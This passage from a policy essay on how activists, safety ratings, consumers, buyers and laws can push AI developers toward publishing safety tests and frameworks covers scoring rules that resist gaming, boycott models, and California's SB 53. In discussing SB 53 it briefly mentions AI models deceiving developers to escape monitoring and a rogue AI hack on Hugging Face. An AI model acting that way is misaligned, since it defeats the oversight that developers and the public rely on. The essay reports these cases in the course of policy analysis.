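The cooperative group therefore profits from another group's campaign and could gain by helping to fund it. In the game, each $10 it gave the confrontational group cost it $12 in future achievements. The first $10 was worth giving because it raised the predicted offer by $15. The next $10 raised the offer by only $7, a net loss for the cooperative group alone. But the confrontational group's target also had to give up another $7, so a donor who cared about the total would get $14 for $12. Half of the 161 participants in this role gave $10 and 17 percent gave $20. About a third gave nothing, which suggests that they had not noticed how much they depended on the threat.

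A donor who wants AI developers to publish more could apply this by funding one group to campaign and another to help developers design the reports. The donor would have to disclose that it funds both, because a developer that discovers its adviser and the campaigners share a funder may stop sharing anything with the adviser.

In the experiment, when the confrontational group had to threaten both firms equally, the firm that already had a privacy policy offered about $49 to $50 on average. When the group could set a separate budget for each firm, it threatened that firm less, and the firm's average offer fell to about $45. The firm without a policy still offered about $53. Going easier on adopters makes adopting more attractive, but it also reduces the pressure on them to improve further. The experiment cannot establish whether the added incentive is worth the lost pressure, because the firm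 received its policy at the start and never had to decide whether to adopt one.

Working with a cooperative activist group gives a company only limited protection from other activists. After Walmart began working with the Environmental Defense Fund in 2005, some environmental critics may have eased off as a result, but union-backed activists kept attacking the company over its treatment of unions. During the nine years that People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals worked with McDonald's, a more extreme group, the Animal Rights Militia, damaged two of the company's restaurants in California.

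PETA ended its truce with McDonald's in 2009 and launched a campaign against it, because it thought the company had fallen behind Burger King and Wendy's on how chickens were slaughtered. PETA was judging McDonald's by what its rivals were doing. This kind of standard suits AI, where nobody can say what good testing will look like in three years. It also gives a leading developer some security, since a group that judges by comparison has no reason to attack the developer that is ahead. But if every developer gets worse together, the leader keeps its reward.

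A cooperative group that needs a developer's permission to see unreleased models may be tempted to judge the developer leniently, because it could lose that access if its verdict is unfavourable. Someone else should therefore decide whether the developer has earned the credit, preferably an organisation that neither advises the developer nor campaigns against it.

### How safety ratings treat missing information

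Ratings are an obvious way to hand out credit, but a rater has to decide what to do about a company that publishes nothing.

The Future of Life Institute's index leaves much of this to judgement. The institute collects public documents, sends developers a questionnaire, and asks outside experts to give letter grades. An expert can mark a company down heavily for a missing document, or assume that the company does more than it says. The experts can consider context that a formula would miss, but a developer can't predict how much it would gain by publishing a bad result. The institute also campaigns, as it did against Anthropic in November 2026. A high grade is less of a reward if it comes from an organisation that is denouncing the company that month, even when the grade and the complaint concern different things.

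Stelling and colleagues score safety frameworks on what the documents commit each company to do. A precaution that a company takes but leaves out of its framework earns little or no credit. This gives companies a reason to put their precautions in writing, but it could also reward a well-written framework that nobody follows.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, gives a company one point for each specified piece of information it discloses. Unflattering information also earns the point, so hiding bad news never improves a company's score. But the index measures only openness, so a company could score well while building dangerous models.

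How raters treat missing information affects whether companies publish their safety tests. Suppose Company A publishes ten tests, three of which its model fails, and Company B publishes none. A rater who counts known failures would give A three and B zero and rank B as safer, which would give developers a reason to stop publishing.

Suppose the rater instead gives one point for each published test and another for each pass, up to ten tests. Company A gets 10 points for publishing and 7 for passing, or 17 out of 20. Company B gets nothing. A now earns a point for publishing a failure rather than hiding it, so it has a reason to publish all ten results.

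But A could do better by choosing easier tests. The table compares its options.

| | Tests published | Tests passed | Points out of 20 | Share of points available on published tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the original ten | 10 | 7 | 17 | 85% |
| Hide the three failures | 7 | 7 | 14 | 100% |
| Replace the three failures with easy tests | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100% |

The rule fails if the rater divides by only the points available on the tests a company chose to publish. As the last column shows, A could then raise its score from 85 to 100 percent by hiding its failures. The rater has to divide by the same 20 points for every company.

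Company A could still choose easy tests, or split one simple test into four and count each part. To prevent this, the rater should choose the ten tests and give two points for a pass, one for a published failure and none for a missing result. Company A could still train its model on the exact questions, so the rater should keep some questions secret and change them between models.

Even a fair total can hide the most important result. A developer that passes nine tests but fails the one on helping people make biological weapons would get 19 out of 20. A rater should therefore publish each result beside the total, and could withhold the top grade from any developer that hasn't corrected a failure on the most serious tests. Once the developer fixes the problem and passes a new test, it gets the extra point as a modest reward.

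The score also doesn't show that A's model is safer than B's. Company B may have run the same tests privately and passed them all. Its score of zero means only that B has given outsiders no reason to believe this. That is appropriate for a rating meant to encourage disclosure, but a government deciding which model is more dangerous would need to run its own tests on B's model.

### What consumers rewarded in the Pentagon dispute

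Consumers gave Anthropic a large and sudden reward in early 2026, just after the Pentagon blacklisted the company for limiting military use of Claude and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the military. By 28 February, Claude was the most popular free app in Apple's American store. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that American downloads of Claude rose 51 percent that day and that removals of ChatGPT rose 295 percent from the day before.

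Those figures cover a single weekend. Few people delete an app on an ordinary day, so removals can quadruple while most users stay, and ChatGPT still had many times as many users as Claude. Downloading an app is free, and new users may stop using it once the news coverage fades.

It is much less clear whether the gain lasted. Anthropic was worth more than OpenAI by May, but in large part because of business customers, who had been choosing Claude for its abilities well before the dispute. A better measure would be how many of the people who joined that weekend still used or paid for Claude several months later, compared with people who joined in an ordinary week. A rise in total users could also be due to the better models Anthropic released during the year.

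The reward was also only loosely connected to safety structures. Consumers flocked to Anthropic even though it dropped its promise to pause in the same month. They were responding to a simple story in which one company refused the Pentagon and another agreed, whereas few people would download an app because its maker had improved its test reports.

Campaigners could still use such moments to tell new customers what to ask for next. Someone who chose Claude because of the Pentagon dispute might care whether Anthropic publishes its risk reports on time, if a group they trust told them when one was late. Without that follow-up, a developer may conclude that a dramatic refusal every year or two helps its image more than routine work nobody sees.

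### Signs that a reward is failing

Vaguer promises are the easiest warning sign to spot. In its latest report on cage-free eggs, Radisson says it will focus on implementation "rather than setting additional time-bound public targets", according to LiveNews.co.nz. Kraft Heinz, which once had a worldwide pledge, now says that outside North America and Europe it will "continue to monitor the availability and affordability of cage-free eggs". Neither statement sets a deadline that the company could be held to.

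To look for the same change in an AI developer's framework, a campaigner can count the commitments that name a threshold, an action and a deadline, and compare the count with the previous version's. The comparison should include new commitments as well as lost ones. Anthropic's 2026 policy would lose points for the missing promise to pause and regain some for its regular risk reports. A developer may honestly drop a threshold because it turned out to measure nothing, but it should then be able to say what it will measure instead.

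A drop in published results is harder to interpret, because a developer may retire tests that every model now passes. It helps to compare the tests the developer published for its last model with those for the new one. If the missing tests are mostly ones the old model nearly failed, the developer is probably hiding something. Such tests can go missing even when the total stays at ten, as the scoring example shows.

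A company can also keep a safety structure after the structure has lost its authority. A campaigner could ask whether a safety committee can stop a release, who can overrule it, and whether its members keep their jobs if they object. A committee that has never stopped a release may still have influence, since engineers might fix problems early when they know it will review their work. But it should be able to name tests it added or launches it changed. If it can't do so after several models, activists are probably rewarding the developer for a committee that has little effect on its releases.

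When these signs appear, a group should withdraw credit in proportion and say what the developer must do to regain it. A developer that has weakened one promise should lose the praise it received for that promise, but it should still rank above a developer that never made one if the rest of its work is better.

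## Pressing companies that ignore public criticism

Praise and the threat of losing it matter only to a company that wants to look responsible, and some laggards care little about that. A laggard may also have an owner whom other shareholders cannot outvote, earn little from consumers, or operate in a country where campaigners have no established presence.

All of this applies to DeepSeek. It has no published safety framework to defend, its founder Liang Wenfeng controls it, and it is based in Hangzhou. Anyone can download its models for free, so the company loses little or no money when a user stops using them.

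xAI and Meta are easier to reach, since both are American and have consumer products. But Elon Musk controls SpaceX, xAI's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg holds special shares that carry most of the votes at Meta. A shareholder proposal cannot pass there if Zuckerberg opposes it. Meta also earns nearly all its money from advertisers, while most of its users pay nothing. Neither company has built its image on safety, so evidence of carelessness probably hurts it less than it would hurt Anthropic.

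When a company has a controlling owner, campaigners have only one person to persuade. However, Musk signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause and launched xAI the same year.

In Baron's 2016 model, some firms are so hard to hurt that they ignore activists and maximise their profits. Radical activists can threaten some firms that moderate activists can't, but meeting their demands costs a firm more. Laggards that moderate groups can't move may therefore face pressure only from the groups whose demands they are least willing to meet.

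### Whether consumers stay away

Evidence from American stores suggests that consumers seldom punish a company for long. In *Do Consumers Vote with Their Feet in Response to Negative ESG News*, Dube, Lee and Wang (2026) tracked store visits after bad news about a company's environmental, social or governance conduct and found no significant change on average. The University of Iowa, where Wang teaches, reports in *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* (2026) that the data covered more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020 and included card purchases as well as visits.

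The average combines two opposite reactions, with shoppers visiting less often in counties that cared more about these issues and more often in the counties that cared least. Even the decrease was modest and faded within six weeks. Visits did fall on average when national or global media covered the story, but a missing safety framework will rarely get that kind of coverage.

Other studies find stronger effects. *Do Consumers Care About ESG* (2026), which uses barcode records of retail sales, reports that negative environmental and social news significantly reduced demand, and that a firm lost sales to rivals with better ratings. Barcode records can show when a shopper visits the same supermarket but picks a different soap, which a count of visits would miss. This difference in data cannot explain the result of *Consumers’ Reactions to Corporate ESG Performance*, which also counts store visits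 and finds a drop that did not reverse. Campaigners can safely conclude only that a lasting consumer response is possible but not reliable.

Wang gives Target as an exception. It gave in to pressure from anti-LGBTQ groups by scaling back some merchandise, then lost shoppers who supported LGBTQ rights, and its sales had not recovered. A boycott of xAI's chatbot, Grok, could provoke a similar reaction from the other side and attract people who admire Musk or dislike the campaigners. If xAI gained as many customers as it lost, the boycott would not threaten the company.

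### Boycotting a large firm or a small one

The size of the target also matters. *A Theory of Consumer Boycotts under Symmetric Information and Imperfect Competition* (Innes, 2004) models an activist group facing two competing firms, one larger than the other. Each firm can use a clean production method or a cheaper, dirty one.

Suppose clean production costs $3 more per item, and a firm that gives in after a boycott starts must spend another $1 per item to repair the damage. The firm will give in once the boycott makes its product at least $4 less attractive to buyers. Agreeing before a boycott saves the extra $1, so a believable threat can be enough to make the firm agree.

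A boycott strong enough to change a firm costs the activist the same whether the firm is large or small, but changing the large firm cleans up more production. The activist may therefore be willing to pay for such a boycott only against the large firm, which then gives in before the boycott starts or soon after. The small firm faces a weaker boycott and finds it cheaper to lose some customers than to change. The activist continues that boycott anyway because the customers who leave go to the cleaner firm.

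The order in which the activist approaches the firms can also matter. In one version of the model, both firms refuse if the activist starts with the small one. The small firm gains nothing by agreeing first, because the large firm would then agree as well and neither would have an advantage. If the activist starts with the large firm, at least one firm becomes clean. The large firm may agree at once. If it refuses, the small firm agrees to expose its rival to a decisive boycott. This counts against the Midas Project's plan of starting with a small company like Cognition and working up to larger ones.

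American boycotts from 1988 to 1995 partly fit the theory. Innes found that those lasting less than six months mostly targeted the dominant firms in their industries, while longer ones targeted a wider group of leading companies. But a short boycott may have ended because the activists gave up, so its length does not show that it worked.

If the theory applies to AI, a boycott of xAI would probably be small, long and unsuccessful, though it would move some customers to developers with stronger safety structures. Moving customers would reduce harm less than it does in the theory, where each firm's harm is proportional to its sales. A frontier model with few customers could still help someone build a weapon, so moving half of them to a rival would not halve the danger.

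### Pressing the companies around a laggard

Baron notes that firms too hard to hurt directly may still be vulnerable through secondary targets. Suppose proper testing would cost a laggard $20 million a year, while a public campaign against it would cost it only $2 million. The laggard would ignore the campaign.

The laggard also has ten large business customers, each of which brings in $2.5 million of profit a year. Switching to another developer would cost a customer $500,000, and a campaign against it for staying would cost it $1 million, so each customer would rather switch. If only one leaves, the laggard loses $2.5 million and still does nothing. Testing would cost the laggard as much as losing eight customers, so it agrees to test only if at least nine would otherwise leave.

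Customers should ask for the tests and set a deadline before they leave, because a customer that has already left can no longer threaten to. Campaigners also need many customers to set the same deadline. A joint refusal to buy could raise antitrust questions, but each customer can separately adopt a rule that campaigners have published.

Campaigners who press a laggard's customers could easily recreate the original problem. The customers most likely to listen are those that already care about responsible purchasing, and if campaigns mainly target them, other companies will learn not to discuss how they choose AI suppliers. Campaigners can avoid this by choosing which customers to press based on how much they buy from the laggard.

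A university or city that buys only from developers with published test results sets the same condition for every bidder, and meeting it costs less for a company that has already adopted safety structures than for one that hasn't. But a public purchaser can also press a company to loosen its safeguards, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

Investors have less influence over these three developers than over most large companies, because each has a controlling owner. Lenders and potential buyers of new shares have more influence than existing shareholders, since they can ask for conditions before providing money. New York's new law will require large developers to tell the state who owns them. A privately held company will have to list everyone with a stake of at least 5 percent, but one with a publicly traded parent will have to list only owners of at least 50 percent.

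A large buyer can sometimes use its contracts to regulate suppliers that campaigners cannot reach. Abito and colleagues cite research showing that Walmart has more than 10,000 Chinese suppliers and would be China's eighth-largest trading partner if it were a country.

DeepSeek is harder to pressure through cloud companies because American ones can download its models and offer them to customers without paying it. If they stopped, DeepSeek might lose users but little revenue. Asking cloud companies to test any model they host and publish the results would be more useful, because it would protect their customers even if DeepSeek changed nothing. Cloud companies have little influence over xAI and Meta, which run their own data centres.

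Campaigners may target app stores because Apple and Google are well known and control how most people install apps. Removing Grok or DeepSeek would reduce casual use, but people could still open either one in a browser, and business customers do not need the app. Pressure on app stores is better suited to demands about what an app does, such as making sexualised images, than to demands about how a developer tests its next model.

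### What the law now requires

A law applies to companies that lag on safety regardless of their reputation. The table compares the main duties under three laws. All three single out models for the most scrutiny based on the number of calculations, or operations, used to train them.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for new models |
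| Main targets | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same | Providers of models that may pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

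*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large AI developer's framework to explain how the company sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. When the company releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and their results. About every three months, it must also send the state a summary of any risks from using its models internally.

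New York's version is close to California's. A new state office will also be able to write rules, including rules that require companies to publish more, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California asks a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, whereas the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, so laggards could find a vague framework harder to defend in New York.

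The EU requires providers of the riskiest models to evaluate and secure them, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. A provider can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign at all. Meta must still obey the law, but it has to show compliance in some other way. The European Commission gained the power to fine these providers in August 2026.

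The EU rules are also the most likely to cover DeepSeek. They apply to any company that offers its models in the EU, and their computing threshold is a tenth of the American one. DeepSeek is known for training with relatively little computing power and may not earn $500 million a year, so the American laws might not treat it as a large developer even if a state could enforce them in China. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 2027.

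California's rules on incidents have a large gap. An incident usually has to cause death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in losses. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and that the law's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake. A late amendment narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California Legislature analysis.

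California and New York both keep incident reports out of public records, so a company loses less by reporting promptly. California also protects whistleblowers, which makes a hidden incident more likely to come out. Both measures give companies more reason to report incidents honestly. But New York's office must consider passing reports to the attorney general, who can sue, and campaigners in either state will see only anonymised annual summaries.

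Neither California nor the EU appears to have fined a frontier developer under these rules yet. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could take away profits, but presumably under other laws, since SB 53's maximum fine is low.

### What xAI published

xAI and Meta already had frameworks when California passed SB 53, so the laws did not lead either company to write its first one. But the laws made it illegal for a covered developer to withdraw its framework.

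Two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) updated its framework and stated that it complied. Under the framework, xAI could release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. The biology and chemistry questions were xAI's own, so outsiders could check only the honesty limit.

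Six months later, xAI (2026) replaced that document with one that draws on the EU code's safety chapter. xAI added harmful manipulation to the list of risks and promised a full risk assessment at least once a year. It also promised dedicated tests, filters and monitoring for cyberattacks, whereas in the earlier version it had relied on the model's basic training to refuse criminal requests.

The new version of xAI's framework covers more subjects but gives outsiders less to check, because its rules for measuring risks and approving a release contain no numerical limits and no longer name the tests. xAI may have found the old limits meaningless, and the honesty limit nearly was. California requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days, so campaigners can ask xAI why it removed the limits.

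### A minimum that discourages doing more

Once the law requires every large developer to have a framework, having one no longer makes a company stand out. The requirement therefore removes most of the penalty for adopting a basic structure, at least among the developers it covers.

California's law leaves a penalty for promising more than the minimum. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a company that fails to comply with its own framework faces the same maximum fine as one that fails to publish a required document. If a developer promises to let outsiders test every model for two weeks before release and then gives them only ten days, it has broken the law. A rival that wrote only that it "considers outside testing where appropriate" could do none without breaking a promise.

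The $1 million fine is too small to explain much caution, since it is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer and trivial for the biggest. An official finding that a company broke its own safety rules would hurt more, because campaigners and opposing lawyers could use it for years. The American Enterprise Institute favours mandatory transparency partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments. But this applies only to commitments developers have already made, which gives their lawyers a reason to limit how many they make.

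Developers have already found one way to limit the risk. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53. According to TensorFeed, an AI news site, Anthropic and later OpenAI each wrote a compliance document for the law and kept a separate voluntary policy. This lets a company promise more in the voluntary policy without making every promise a legal duty, but it also lets the company drop those promises more easily. The voluntary policy still carries some legal risk, because California also bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them.

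Lawmakers could reduce the penalty for doing more by raising the minimum, so that the rival in the example would also have to allow two weeks of outside testing. They could also be more lenient with a company that promptly reports failing to keep a promise the law did not require. Another California law, SB 813, offers a small reward for going further. It creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and a court may consider an audit when deciding whether a company is liable for harm (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The state has until May 2027 to set the criteria for approving auditors.

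In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory outside verification, auditors placed inside companies, and emergency shutdown powers. Singer and colleagues argue that early decisions about how much detail frameworks must include will shape for years how California manages these risks. Campaigners who can't influence a lagging company directly may achieve more by commenting on those rules than by protesting again.

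The legal minimum could also disappear. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government that actively opposes state regulation of frontier AI, and Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's laws. If the requirement ended, a developer that wrote its framework only to comply could withdraw it. Customers who had made the same tests a condition of purchase would still have some leverage over that developer.

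### Who backed the rules, and why

Companies sometimes support regulation because it hurts their competitors. Innes cites an earlier paper by Innes and Bial in which a firm exceeds pollution standards to encourage the government to tighten them, because its rivals would find tighter standards harder to meet. Critics accuse AI developers that support safety laws, especially Anthropic, of having the same motive.

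Companies that adopted safety frameworks early were not always the ones that supported regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, although OpenAI and Google had already published frameworks. Musk supported the bill, although xAI had no framework then. Anthropic gave it qualified support and endorsed SB 53 a year later. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face.

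SB 53 would also do little to burden competitors. A developer with revenue of $500 million or less doesn't need a framework, and must only publish basic facts about each model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements. Developers with the full set of duties can easily afford to write a framework. A company hoping to burden its rivals would have wanted larger fines, but *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill, whose maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. New York later cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

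Adopters still benefit from these laws. A developer that already pays for testing gains if its rivals must pay too, and it may sincerely think the testing is necessary. The accusation would be more serious against a rule that suited one company's business, such as a ban on downloadable models supported by a developer that doesn't release any. Whatever the motive, campaigners can judge a proposed rule by whether it would make its corporate supporters change what they do now. OpenAI had just suffered the kind of incident a stronger law might cover when it made its request, so it was probably asking for a rule that would bind it as well as its rivals. It may also have expected California to tighten the law anyway.
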